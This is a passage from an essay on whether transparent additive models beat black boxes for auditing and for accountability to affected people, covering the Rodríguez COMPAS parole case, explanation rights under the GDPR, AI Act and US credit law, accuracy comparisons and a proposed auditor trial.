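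A reader of a short formula also sees every term, including those that nobody suspected, while an auditor who works by queries has to decide what to try. Liu and Yang's instructions named the kinds of problem, so they say that their test does not show what a language model finds without that information. There are signs that the information matters. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) included participants who were not told that a model relied on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. None of the explanation methods led these participants to clearly reject the faulty models. In Nusrat and Nusrat's pilot, Claude found the planted fault in all four networks but missed an accidental one, which let through about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing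 structure. Claude was reading weights, and no one has shown that a person with a readable formula would do better.

An additive model is easier to repair than a neural network, but this advantage is smaller than it seems. When Liu and Yang asked GPT-6 Astra to correct the risk for women farmers by editing the network's weights, the correction came close to its target but also shifted other patients' log-odds by about 0.2 on average. However, the owner of any model can instead add a correction to its output, which is how Liu and Yang planted their faults.

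If 15% of the claims in an auditor's report are false, the report also needs checking. A program can check it with more queries. A person can check it more easily if the model is purely additive, because a step at a blood pressure of 180 then has the same size for every patient and appears on one curve. In a black box, the step may exist for some patients and not for others, so the answer depends on which patients the checker tries.

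Either check shows only that the model contains the pattern. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean stroke models. When Liu and Yang tested them on patients who had joined the trial later, 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. A doctor who used a curve to confirm a relationship that did not hold would have read the model correctly but learned nothing reliable about stroke.

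## Transparency and accountability to the people affected

An auditor with query access can test a model thousands of times before anyone uses it, but someone who has just been refused a loan or parole usually has one score, no way to query the model and limited time to object. This person needs accountability, which means that whoever made the decision must give reasons to a body that can question them and impose consequences, such as reversing the decision or ordering compensation. That body might be a court, a regulator or an appeals panel, and the affected person usually has to bring the case to it.

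Auditing alone does not make a model's owner accountable to the people affected, because the owner may be free to ignore any fault the auditor reports. A user's understanding of the model is not enough either. A loan officer may know the points table by heart while the applicant has nobody to complain to. Accountability also does not require the user to understand the model, since a court can overturn a refusal by an officer who has never read the table.

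### What institutions owe and what disclosure achieves

Advocates of transparency make two claims about accountability. The normative claim is that institutions owe people the real reasons for a decision, whether or not giving them improves outcomes. The empirical claim is that when institutions disclose their reasons, people find errors, contest them and get them corrected.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue for transparency both as a matter of fair procedure and for its practical effects. They note that statistical definitions of fairness largely conflict with one another, and they propose transparency as a different, procedural kind of fairness. In their view, it is unfair to make life-changing decisions with an error-prone system "without entitlement to a clear, verifiable, explanation". They also argue that, in practice,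 errors in secret models go unnoticed.

A user study could count against the empirical claim that showing people the model helps them get wrong decisions reversed. Researchers could give some applicants refused by a bank the points table and others only the decision, then count how many wrong refusals each group got reversed. A null result would not show that the bank had no duty to hand over the table, just as low turnout does not show that people have no right to vote. A study could still show that a particular document fails to fulfil that duty. A bank that sends applicants a forty-page formula has not really given them its reasons if hardly anyone can tell from it why they were refused.

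The existing user studies provide little evidence about the empirical claim. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025), a paper about public services, cites the apartment-price experiments as evidence of the limits of transparency. But the participants in those experiments were pricing other people's apartments. They faced no decision about themselves, so they had no mistakes in their own records to spot and nothing to appeal.

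### The Rodríguez case

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later he applied for parole in New York, having had no disciplinary infractions in the past decade. The parole board refused in July 2016, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct. Rebecca Wexler, a defence lawyer he had written to, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

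On Rodríguez's COMPAS form, the evaluator had ticked yes to "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" Rodríguez could see the answer but not how much it counted, because the company keeps the weights secret. So he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man's form matched his except on that question. Another man was reassessed with only that answer changed, from yes to no, and his score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. This was in effect the test an auditor would have run, by querying the model twice with only that answer changed. Rodríguez's own score would have fallen by a similar amount only if the answer counted about equally for everyone, as it does in an additive model.

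Rodríguez complained in writing, and in September a rehabilitation coordinator agreed that the answer should change before his next hearing, but nobody changed it. He filed a formal grievance, which also failed, and in January 2017 he went before the board again with the same score. This time the commissioners granted him parole.

In her shorter account, *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017), Wexler says the prisoner could not explain the error's effect or persuade anyone to correct it because the weights were secret. Her longer account supports this less well, because in it he had shown the effect and persuaded the coordinator, but the score stayed the same.

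| Step | What happened | What a published points table would have changed | What else the step required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the recorded answer | He read it on his form | Nothing | Access to his own file |
| Showing that it was wrong | He pointed to his clean record | Little, because the question asks for an opinion | A clear definition of "notable", and someone to settle disputes |
| Working out its effect | He compared forms with other prisoners | He could have looked up the points | Nothing |
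| Getting it corrected | The coordinator agreed, but nobody acted | Perhaps a stronger complaint | Staff with a duty and a deadline to correct errors, or a lawyer to press them |
| Getting a new decision | He waited for his next hearing | Nothing directly | A right of appeal or an early rehearing |

A published table of the weights would have fully solved only one of these problems, but it is an important one. Without the weights, prisoners cannot tell whether an error is worth contesting unless they find someone whose form is nearly identical to theirs, and few can. A lawyer deciding whether to take the case would want to know this too.

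Rodríguez needed to know only how many points one answer carried. He could have learned that even from a formula too long to pass Lipton's strict test of transparency. A prison computer that let him change the answer and see the new score would also have shown him, without revealing the formula. His case is therefore a stronger argument for giving people access to a model than for replacing a complex model with a simple one.

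It is also unclear how much the error harmed him. The second board released him despite the uncorrected score, so a high score did not rule out parole, but the first board might have decided differently if the score had been low.

Some states use simple, transparent arithmetic scores for parole, according to Brenner et al. (2020) in *Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*. New York did not switch to one after the Rodríguez case. Six years later, the law professor Martha Rayner was still criticising the state's parole board for relying on a version of COMPAS that outsiders could not examine (Fordham Law's *Times Union*, 2023).

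Contesting scores also corrects errors in only one direction, because someone whose score is wrongly low has no reason to complain. Auditors have to find those errors. Rudin and colleagues mention that wrong inputs have affected transparent scores too, in at least one case leading to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail.

### Legal rights to an explanation

Three laws show what institutions currently have to tell people:

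| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can demand | Does it require a transparent model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (the GDPR) | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | An intelligible account of how the system used their data | No |
| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | Significant decisions based on the output of most high-risk AI systems | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
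| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Refusals of credit, whether by a person or a model | The specific main reasons | No |

The main authority on the GDPR right is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet would not explain the score, citing trade secrets. The little it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good.

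An Austrian court asked an expert what information CK would need. The expert's list included the formula, the value CK received for each factor and the ranges within which everyone receives the same value. Together, these amount to a points table. The expert also wanted the company to supply other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check whether it had told the truth. Rodríguez had made the same kind of comparison with his fellow prisoners.

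The Court of Justice held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so that she could contest the result. It also held that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The Austrian court could instead decide that it was enough for the company to tell CK how much different data would have changed the result. A lender can work this out for any model by changing one fact at a time and rerunning it. The answer describes the model's behaviour exactly, unlike an approximate post-hoc explanation.

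CK would still have to trust the company's answer, whereas anyone with a points table can recalculate the score. The Court partly addressed this by requiring a company that claims a trade secret to show the material to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law may not contain a general rule excluding such material. A short points table would probably count as intelligible, since the Court objected to complexity, but the judgment does not discuss one.

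The case also shows how slowly a right can be enforced. In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had to give CK an explanation, and that decision became final. More than five years later, the courts were still deciding what CK should receive.

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers cases in which a person makes the final decision, such as a loan officer who consults a score. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), an explanation is meaningful if it answers the questions that a person's role entitles them to ask. Someone with a right to correct errors needs to see the errors, and someone with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors counted. Brännström and colleagues propose this as a test of system design, not an interpretation of the statute,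 but it shows why a transparent model can be insufficient. A job applicant who asks "why did you reject me?" is asking about the whole process, and the formula will not explain the rejection if a recruiter overruled the score.

American law requires less detail. A lender that refuses credit must accurately name the factors it scored, but need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules, *Comment for 1002.9*. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". But America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that lenders cannot simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

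The interpretation allows several ways of choosing the reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed. Take the applicant from the invented points table, who scored 45 when 50 was needed, and suppose that people who just passed averaged 51, including the 10 starting points:

| Input | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
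|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| Late payments | 10 | 17 | 7 |
| Share of credit limit in use | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Time in current job | 5 | 3 | None |

The lender would name late payments, and perhaps length of credit history. It would not mention card use, even though bringing that below 30% of the limit would raise the score to 55 and is probably the quickest change the applicant could make. The full table would show this, as would the kind of answer the Court of Justice suggested.

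This method suits additive models because they produce separate points for each factor. A lender using a neural network has to estimate each factor's contribution with a post-hoc method, and risks naming the wrong factors. This gives lenders a practical reason to choose a transparent model, but does not legally require them to.

In a circular, CFPB (2023) told lenders using AI not to pick reasons from a sample form if those were not the real reasons. The agency has since withdrawn the circular (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). But the statute, the regulation and its official interpretation did not change, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), so lenders must still give accurate reasons.

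Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that, since July 2026, the regulation has no longer recognised disparate impact, the principle that a neutral rule can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on one group. An applicant who discovers such an effect therefore has one fewer ground for complaint under that regulation, however clearly the lender explains the refusal.

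### Readable models that owners keep secret

Lenders have a commercial reason to disclose as little as possible. Rudin concedes that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if customers could work out the scores themselves. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) try to remove this obstacle with a method that gives true explanations while hiding most of the model. The lender's staff can read the whole model, which remains a black box to the applicant.

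Suppose a lender refuses everyone with an income below $5,000. If it told refused applicants this rule, a competitor could learn it by posing as an applicant and being refused once. So the method adds conditions that are true of the applicant, chosen so that the explanation covers as few people in the lender's data as possible. A refused 19-year-old might learn that the lender refuses people with an income below $5,000 who are also 20 or younger. This is true, since the lender refuses all such people. Zhong and colleagues argue that the lender could have split its rule into one for people up to 20 and another for everyone older, without changing any decision, and then quoted the first.

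The explanation would still mislead the applicant. Someone who waited until 21 and applied again with the same income would be refused again. The applicant could check whether the lender had recorded the right income and age, which would have helped in a case like Rodríguez's, but could not tell which of the two mattered. This seems unlikely to satisfy the Court of Justice's suggestion that companies explain how different data would have changed the result. In the United States, the reasons must relate only to factors actually scored, so the lender would have to argue that splitting the rule on paper made age a scored factor.

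Zhong and colleagues write that explanations should ideally "provide little more information than if they were absent". This aim is reasonable for protecting a model from competitors, but it conflicts with helping an applicant contest a refusal. It also shows that an organisation can adopt a transparent model without becoming more accountable to the people it scores.

Secrecy may be less necessary than companies claim. Washington Monthly describes two rival programs that match DNA samples. The developer of TrueAllele says that showing its code to defendants would ruin the company. The developer of STRmix, who claims 54% of the American market, lets defendants examine its code under a court order that bars them from sharing it. A lender could similarly show its full model to an applicant's expert without publishing it.

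### Who uses what institutions disclose

Kemper and Kolkman argue that disclosure produces accountability only if an audience can critically examine what is disclosed. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) restates this point. Murray-Rust and colleagues add that people must be able to act on what they learn. Rodríguez, for example, understood his form better than the people who filled it in but could not make them change it.

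Two of the successes described in Washington Monthly depended on experts. After a judge ordered New York City to show a defendant the code of its own DNA software, expert witnesses quickly found an undisclosed function that was likely to favour prosecutors. When PredPol, a company that forecasts where crimes will happen, published a general description of its method, outside researchers rebuilt it and showed that it could keep sending police to neighbourhoods over-represented in police records, even if crime was spread evenly across the city. Both cases required access rather than a model simple enough for a layperson to follow, and the DNA case also required a court willing to order that access. A determined layperson can sometimes manage alone. Daniel Rigmaiden, defending himself from a prison cell, exposed a secret police device for tracking phones after finding its name in his 14,000-page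 court file.

COMPAS had critics, but its developer kept the formula secret. To work out how COMPAS used age, Rudin and colleagues plotted defendants' scores against their ages and looked at the lowest score at each age. They assumed that almost nothing besides age added to these defendants' scores, so the lower edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. According to the developer's documentation, that edge should have been a straight line, but it was curved. They concluded that the documentation was probably wrong, and that ProPublica's accusation of racial bias rested on a mistaken assumption about age. They could not confirm either conclusion without the formula. A published formula would have shown how COMPAS used age and race, so critics would only have had to debate whether that use was fair.

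These cases show that disclosure can expose faults, but they are stories that advocates selected, so they cannot show how often it helps an ordinary applicant. That depends on a chain of events:

share of wrong decisions corrected = P(person notices the error) × P(person contests it, having noticed) × P(the contest succeeds)

Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 20% of them notice the error. If 10% of those contest it and 30% of the contests succeed, the bank corrects six refusals. If publishing the points table raised the share who notice to 60%, the bank would correct 18. With a better appeals process, in which 90% of contests succeeded, publishing the table would raise the number of corrections from 18 to 54. The table would therefore add 36 corrections under the better process, compared with 12 under the weaker one, so a null result from a place with weak appeals would be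 little evidence about its effect in a place with strong ones.

Even a large trial could miss the improvement from six to 18. A trial with 1,000 wrong refusals in each group would have about a 70% chance of detecting it, and the researchers would first need another way to identify which refusals were wrong.

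## The objection that unmeasured benefits cannot be refuted

With the benefits to users in doubt, the case for transparent models rests largely on auditing and accountability, where there is little evidence either way. A sceptic can object as follows:

1. If no result could count against a claim, no result can support it.
2. When experiments failed to find benefits to users, defenders of transparent models moved the benefit to auditing and accountability.
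3. Nobody measures those benefits.
4. So they cannot justify preferring a transparent model to a black box.

The first premise is sound. The second is historically inaccurate, and the third rests on the mistaken assumption that benefits nobody has measured cannot be measured. A weaker version of the conclusion still holds, and its force depends on how much accuracy is lost by using a transparent model.

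### Falsifiability and defensive revisions

The first premise comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Einstein's theory of gravity is falsifiable because it implied that the Sun bends starlight by a definite amount, and astronomers could have measured a different amount during the eclipse of 1919. Popper contrasted it with Alfred Adler's psychology, in which feelings of inferiority could explain both why one man pushes a child into the water and why another dies to save the child. Neither act could contradict Adler's theory, so neither was evidence for it.

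Probability theory leads to the same conclusion. A person's belief before a test has to equal the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely they think each result is:

belief now = P(success) × belief after success + P(failure) × belief after failure

Suppose someone is 60% sure that transparent models help auditors, gives a trial an even chance of success, and would be 80% sure after a success. They must then drop to 40% after a failure, because 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60. Someone who would stay at 60% after a failure has no grounds for becoming more confident after a success. Advocates who cite the pneumonia project because doctors spotted the asthma rule must therefore also count any faults the doctors may have missed in a model they could read.

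Some statements don't need this kind of support. An additive model's prediction equals the sum of its terms by definition, and whether institutions owe people reasons is a moral question. But "transparent models help auditors find faults" is an empirical claim, so the premise applies to it.

Whether a claim can be refuted also depends on its wording. No number of null results can refute the claim that somebody benefits from transparent models, because the person who benefits might be someone nobody has studied. A single well-run trial could refute a more specific claim, such as that bank examiners find more faults in an additive model than in a neural network they can only query.

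Popper distrusted changes made to a theory only to rescue it from a bad result. Imre Lakatos, a later philosopher of science, thought that scientists make such changes all the time and that some of them are good. He called a revision progressive if it predicts something new and the prediction turns out to be right, and degenerating if it only explains away the failure. In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed an unseen planet, and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to that spot. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but astronomers looked for it and never found it.

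By this standard, a move from user benefits to auditing would be acceptable if it led to new predictions and people tested them.

### When advocates made each claim

The second premise implies that the auditing claim came after the null results. The dates show otherwise:

| Date | Source | Claim or result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Rudin's project on New York's electrical grid | Reading the models exposed problems in the data |
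| 2015 | Caruana and colleagues | Experts can find and repair dangerous patterns, such as the asthma effect |
| 2016 | Lipton | People want interpretable models partly to check whether automated decisions are ethical |
| February 2018 | First preprint of the apartment-price experiments | Seeing the formula did not bring people closer to the model's predictions |
| November 2018 | Preprint of Rudin's paper | Transparent models help with troubleshooting, accountability and judges' decisions |

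Caruana and colleagues made the auditing claim about a 1990s project, more than two years before the apartment preprint. Only the last entry comes after the null result. Rudin (2018), in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, names high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting as the two main reasons for wanting an interpretable model, and traces the author's work on such models to the electrical-grid project. Rudin (2018) also still claims benefits for users. It suggests that judges would notice that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the charge, which is the kind of claim that the apartment experiments put in doubt.

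The sceptic still has a point. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers gave diverse and sometimes non-overlapping reasons for wanting interpretability. With so many reasons, a defender can answer each null result by pointing to another benefit, even if nobody invented that benefit to explain the result away. Some defenders may also have changed which benefit they emphasise. And if nobody has tested a predicted benefit, it is no better supported for having been predicted long ago.

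### Unmeasured and unmeasurable benefits

The third premise is partly true. Researchers have counted how many planted faults data scientists, laypeople and a language model could find, so auditing can be measured. But they have not compared experts who can read a model's formula with experts who can only query an equally accurate black box. They could also measure accountability by counting how many wrong decisions people get reversed, but they have not done so.

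Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, show what can happen when a field puts off such tests. One of their examples is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a neural network's output. The maps looked convincing, but many of the methods produced nearly identical maps even after researchers reset the networks' parameters, erasing everything the networks had learned. In another experiment, the maps did not help people predict what a network would do. Leavitt and Morcos blame the field's reliance on intuition and its neglect of controlled experiments with people.

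They also show how to strengthen a vague hypothesis in stages. Their example begins with the statement that neurons which respond to particular features are "the foundation" of how a network functions, and ends with two rival predictions about what happens when researchers switch those neurons off. The claim about auditing can go through the same stages:

| Strength | The claim about transparent models | What could count against it |
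|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Transparency is the foundation of responsible AI | Nothing, because "foundation" has no clear meaning |
| Weak | Some experts have found faults by reading a transparent model | Very little, and it leaves open whether they would have found the faults anyway |
| Average | Auditors find more planted faults in a transparent model than in a black box they can query | A trial in which they do not |
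| Strong | The advantage is largest for rare faults that nobody suspects, and shrinks as the number of plots grows. If auditors only need something to look at, post-hoc explanations will help just as much | A trial in which the advantage follows a different pattern, or post-hoc explanations do as well |

The pneumonia and electrical-grid stories support the weak version. Advocates usually want to conclude something closer to the average one.

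Later papers have asked for more testable claims, but none has tested this one. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes a test of whether a model is inherently explainable. An analyst divides the model into parts, states what each part does and how the parts combine, and backs each statement with evidence. The model passes if the statements cover all of it. The paper applies the test to PREDICT, a model of heart-disease risk that doctors in New Zealand use. A regulator could check each statement and might find one false, so the test improves on calling a model transparent because it looks simple. But Merry and colleagues note that a model can pass and still be wrong about the world, and passing does not show that an auditor would notice the error.

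Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that a claim to have found the cause of a neural network's error is falsifiable only if it has a stable component, predictable effects when that component is changed, and clear criteria for success. Additive models meet the first two requirements by design. Deleting the asthma term from a purely additive model shifts the log-odds of every patient with asthma by the same known amount. The third requirement is harder to meet, because the available test data could not show whether the deletion made the pneumonia model safer.

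Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues make the broadest complaint in *Position* (2026). Their co-authors include Rudin and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, who worked on the apartment experiments. The team used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It classified 77% as proposing a new method and only 11% as including a user study. The team checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three quarters said the methods had helped at least moderately, but 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

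Moshkovitz and colleagues direct this criticism at post-hoc methods. They cite Rudin's published paper in describing transparent models as preferable where feasible. A sceptic could reasonably ask them to hold transparent models to the same standard, since an auditor's feeling that a points table helped is no more reliable than a developer's feeling that a saliency map did.

The sceptic can also concede that the auditing claim is testable. But Caruana and colleagues published their paper eleven years ago, and if advocates have left the claim untested for that long, the sceptic can ask why anyone should give it much weight.

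How much the lack of published trials should lower someone's belief that transparency helps auditors depends on how likely it is that somebody ran a trial and did not publish it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody has run a good trial, with 80% power, and that researchers publish every success but only half of their null results. The chance of seeing no published trial is then 82% if transparency helps and about 90% if it does not, so someone who started at 50% should drop to 48%. If the chance that somebody ran a trial were 80%, they should drop to 33%. The 20% chance seems more realistic, since experts' time is expensive and machine-learning researchers seldom run even cheap user studies. The lack of published trials is therefore weak evidence against the claim that transparency helps auditors.

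The sceptic is right that the lack of a trial is no evidence for the auditing benefit. Without a trial, belief in that benefit has to rest on anecdotes, arguments about how reading a formula exposes faults, and the few experiments on related tasks. The same applies to the claim that human experts audit just as well with query access.

### How much evidence the choice requires

The objection's conclusion assumes that a benefit counts for nothing until someone has demonstrated it. But a lender has to use some model, and choosing the black box is also a bet on an untested claim, namely that its auditors will manage without a readable formula. A sensible lender would compare what it expects to gain and lose. The transparent model is the better choice if:

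p × B > C

Here p is the probability that transparency helps auditors, B is the number of wrong decisions it would prevent if it does, and C is the number of extra wrong decisions the transparent model makes because it is less accurate.

Suppose the lender scores 100,000 applicants, and one in ten models like this has a serious fault that would cause 5,000 wrong decisions. Suppose also that transparency, if it helps, raises the chance that an auditor finds the fault from 60% to 80%. Then B is 0.1 × 0.2 × 5,000 = 100. With p at 50%, the lender should expect transparency to prevent 50 wrong decisions, so it should accept the transparent model if its accuracy is less than 0.05 percentage points lower. If the two models are equally accurate, the lender should prefer the transparent one even with p at 5%. If the transparent model is a full percentage point less accurate, it makes 1,000 extra mistakes,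 and the auditing benefit would not justify choosing it even with p at 100%.

C need not include the harm to users in some of the apartment experiments, where people who saw the formula corrected the model's errors less. The lender can avoid that harm by giving the formula to its examiners and only the score to its loan officers.

The extra effort of building transparent models is harder to avoid. Rudin acknowledges that they can take more computation and expertise to build, and that many organisations have no analysts trained to do it. Billa and colleagues found that models designed to have few terms took significantly longer to train than other interpretable models.

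COMPAS is a case where weak evidence is enough. Rudin compares it with a list of three rules learned by an algorithm from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its rates of correct and incorrect predictions in that county were similar to those of COMPAS, which costs money to license. A court there would lose almost nothing by switching, so even a small chance of better auditing favours the rules.

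A law requiring transparent models needs more evidence than a single lender's decision to use one. The lender can change its mind, but a law also binds lenders who have good reasons to disagree, and legislators may take years to correct a mistake. Under Rudin's proposal, regulators could hold a company accountable for selling a black box when an equally accurate transparent model exists, so the company would have to find out whether one does. Requiring equal accuracy keeps C low, although companies would still have to pay for the search, and the preprint warns that applying the rule too broadly could drive companies out of markets where they would do some good. Without the accuracy condition, a law would need good evidence that the benefits of auditing are large enough to offset the lost accuracy.

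### What transparent models cost in accuracy

Much therefore depends on how often a transparent model matches the best black box. For models available up to about 2024, the evidence is fairly reassuring. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, using 68,500 runs to tune and test them. Five of the alternatives were black boxes, including random forests, boosted trees and neural networks. Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data, so a readable model can match a black box, though not on every dataset. They judged interpretability by examining the models' plots themselves, so their results do not show whether anyone else could use the plots.

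An older comparison, *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020), similarly found that the best additive models did about as well as boosted trees on ten datasets. The review by Doohan and colleagues favoured neither additive models nor neural networks, and it found few comparisons with newer network designs.

The best black boxes have since improved. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of datasets, most of them artificial. It takes a lender's whole table of past borrowers as input and predicts outcomes for new borrowers without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), a developer's report on one such model, states that these models have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard small and medium-sized benchmarks.

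One of those benchmarks is TabArena, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, built from 51 datasets. It ranks models with Elo ratings, the system chess players use:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating gap / 400))

A random forest with standard settings has a rating of 1000. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports a rating of 1866 for the model of that name, which implies it would beat the random forest about 99% of the time. Progress is so fast that another foundation model, introduced a few weeks later by Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *TabAbax*, ranked only 11th out of 99 entries, with a rating of 1676.

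Elo ratings record how often a model wins, though, and a model can win almost every time by a tiny margin. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan-default datasets. Foundation models came first in 81% of the tests, but the best of them, TabPFN-3, had an average AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for the best boosted trees.

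The gap between TabPFN-3 and logistic regression, the simplest additive model, was larger in some conditions. Baesens and colleagues ran a further experiment on six of the datasets, using standard settings for every method. When 15% of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.783 and logistic regression 0.716. When only 0.25% defaulted, the AUCs were 0.718 and 0.689, and logistic regression slightly outperformed the boosted trees. Logistic regression was also much better than TabPFN-3 at predicting the overall default rate. Its average error was 0.08 percentage points, while TabPFN-3 underestimated the rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average. A lender can usually correct that kind of error afterwards.

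This comparison did not include a modern additive model with curves, which might have come much closer to the black boxes, as one did in the pneumonia data. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built such a model and tested it on 300 datasets, where it ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods. They also removed regions from the middle of 40 datasets, trained the model on the rest, and tested it on the removed regions. It lost significantly less accuracy there than LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method (p = 0.006). This is a measured advantage of additive models that does not depend on anyone reading them.

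But probably nobody could read this model, because it includes a term for every pair of its 25 inputs and so has 25 curves and 300 heat maps. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that a version without the pairs did not do as well. Advocates cannot claim that the same model has both the accuracy of one with 325 plots and the auditing benefits of one with five rows.

Foundation models do not always score highest. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), XGBoost, another kind of boosted trees, outscored TabPFN-3 on two sets of intensive-care records, by 0.819 to 0.792 and 0.792 to 0.759. TabPFN-3 scored higher on the smaller diabetes and heart-disease datasets. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models tend to fall furthest behind when the outcome depends on several inputs acting together, but remain competitive with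 neural networks on small datasets.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, tried to make foundation models more readable by changing the last step so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. They lost no accuracy on 55 datasets. A bank examiner could see which past borrowers counted most towards a refusal. But a neural network still computes how similar two borrowers are, so the model as a whole remains a black box.

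Rudin's rule therefore probably covers fewer cases than it did in 2018. The current evidence about auditing is enough to prefer a short transparent model when it is still as accurate as the best black box. If it is even slightly less accurate, as it may be on many loan datasets, someone needs to measure the auditing benefit to determine whether it outweighs the lost accuracy.

### A trial that could defeat the auditing claim

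A randomised trial could test for an unmeasured benefit. Researchers would recruit people who examine models for a living, such as bank staff who validate credit models, and randomly assign each person a transparent model or a black box. They would plant a fault in the training data, for instance by altering the records of one group of borrowers, and train both models on it so that each learned the fault as it would a real one. The models would need to be about equally accurate.

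Auditors in the transparent group would get the full formula and its plots, while the other group would get unlimited queries and post-hoc explanations. All auditors would have the same time and software, including language models, and would name up to three suspected faults. A judge who did not know the auditor's group would decide whether the planted fault was among them. Extra auditors would receive models with no planted fault, so that the researchers could count false alarms. A pilot would have to confirm that the faults were neither obvious nor impossible to find with queries alone.

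Suppose auditors find 60% of the faults in black boxes, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%. With one fault per auditor and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number they need in each group is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 82

The 0.7 is the average of the two rates. The total of 164 auditors is a lot of experts, but Kaur and colleagues persuaded 197 data scientists to take a survey. If each auditor examined four models, and one person's results were only weakly correlated (0.2), about 33 auditors per group would be enough. Detecting a smaller rise, from 60% to 70%, would take 356 per group with one fault per auditor.

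Advocates should say before the trial which results would change their minds. If both groups of 82 auditors found 60% of the faults, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection would run from about 15 points in favour of the black box to 15 points in favour of the transparent model. That would rule out a 20-point rise in detection from transparency, but not a 10-point rise. To have a good chance of ruling out 10 points, the researchers would need about 300 auditors per group.

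Other results would count against the claim. The transparent group might find more planted faults only because it reported more faults overall, which would raise its false alarms too. The advantage might appear when the model is five rows of points and vanish when it is 60 plots, which would defeat the claim for most of the additive models that can compete with black boxes. Or the transparent group might find significantly fewer faults, as would happen if too much detail distracts experts as it seems to have distracted people pricing apartments.

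Regulators would also learn from a clear success roughly how much accuracy better auditing is worth, which they don't know now. If the trial failed and advocates again switched to a different benefit, such as the ease of repairing a model, they would need to propose a test of that claim too. Otherwise the sceptic's second premise, which is wrong about the history so far, would become true.

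## What follows for laws that require human oversight

Laws on human oversight mostly concern the people who work with a deployed model. The user studies tested people in roughly that position, so their results matter more for these laws than for audits done before deployment. How much they matter depends on what the law requires the overseer to achieve.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for high-risk AI systems, including tools for credit scoring and recruitment. It divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has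 met the Act's other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

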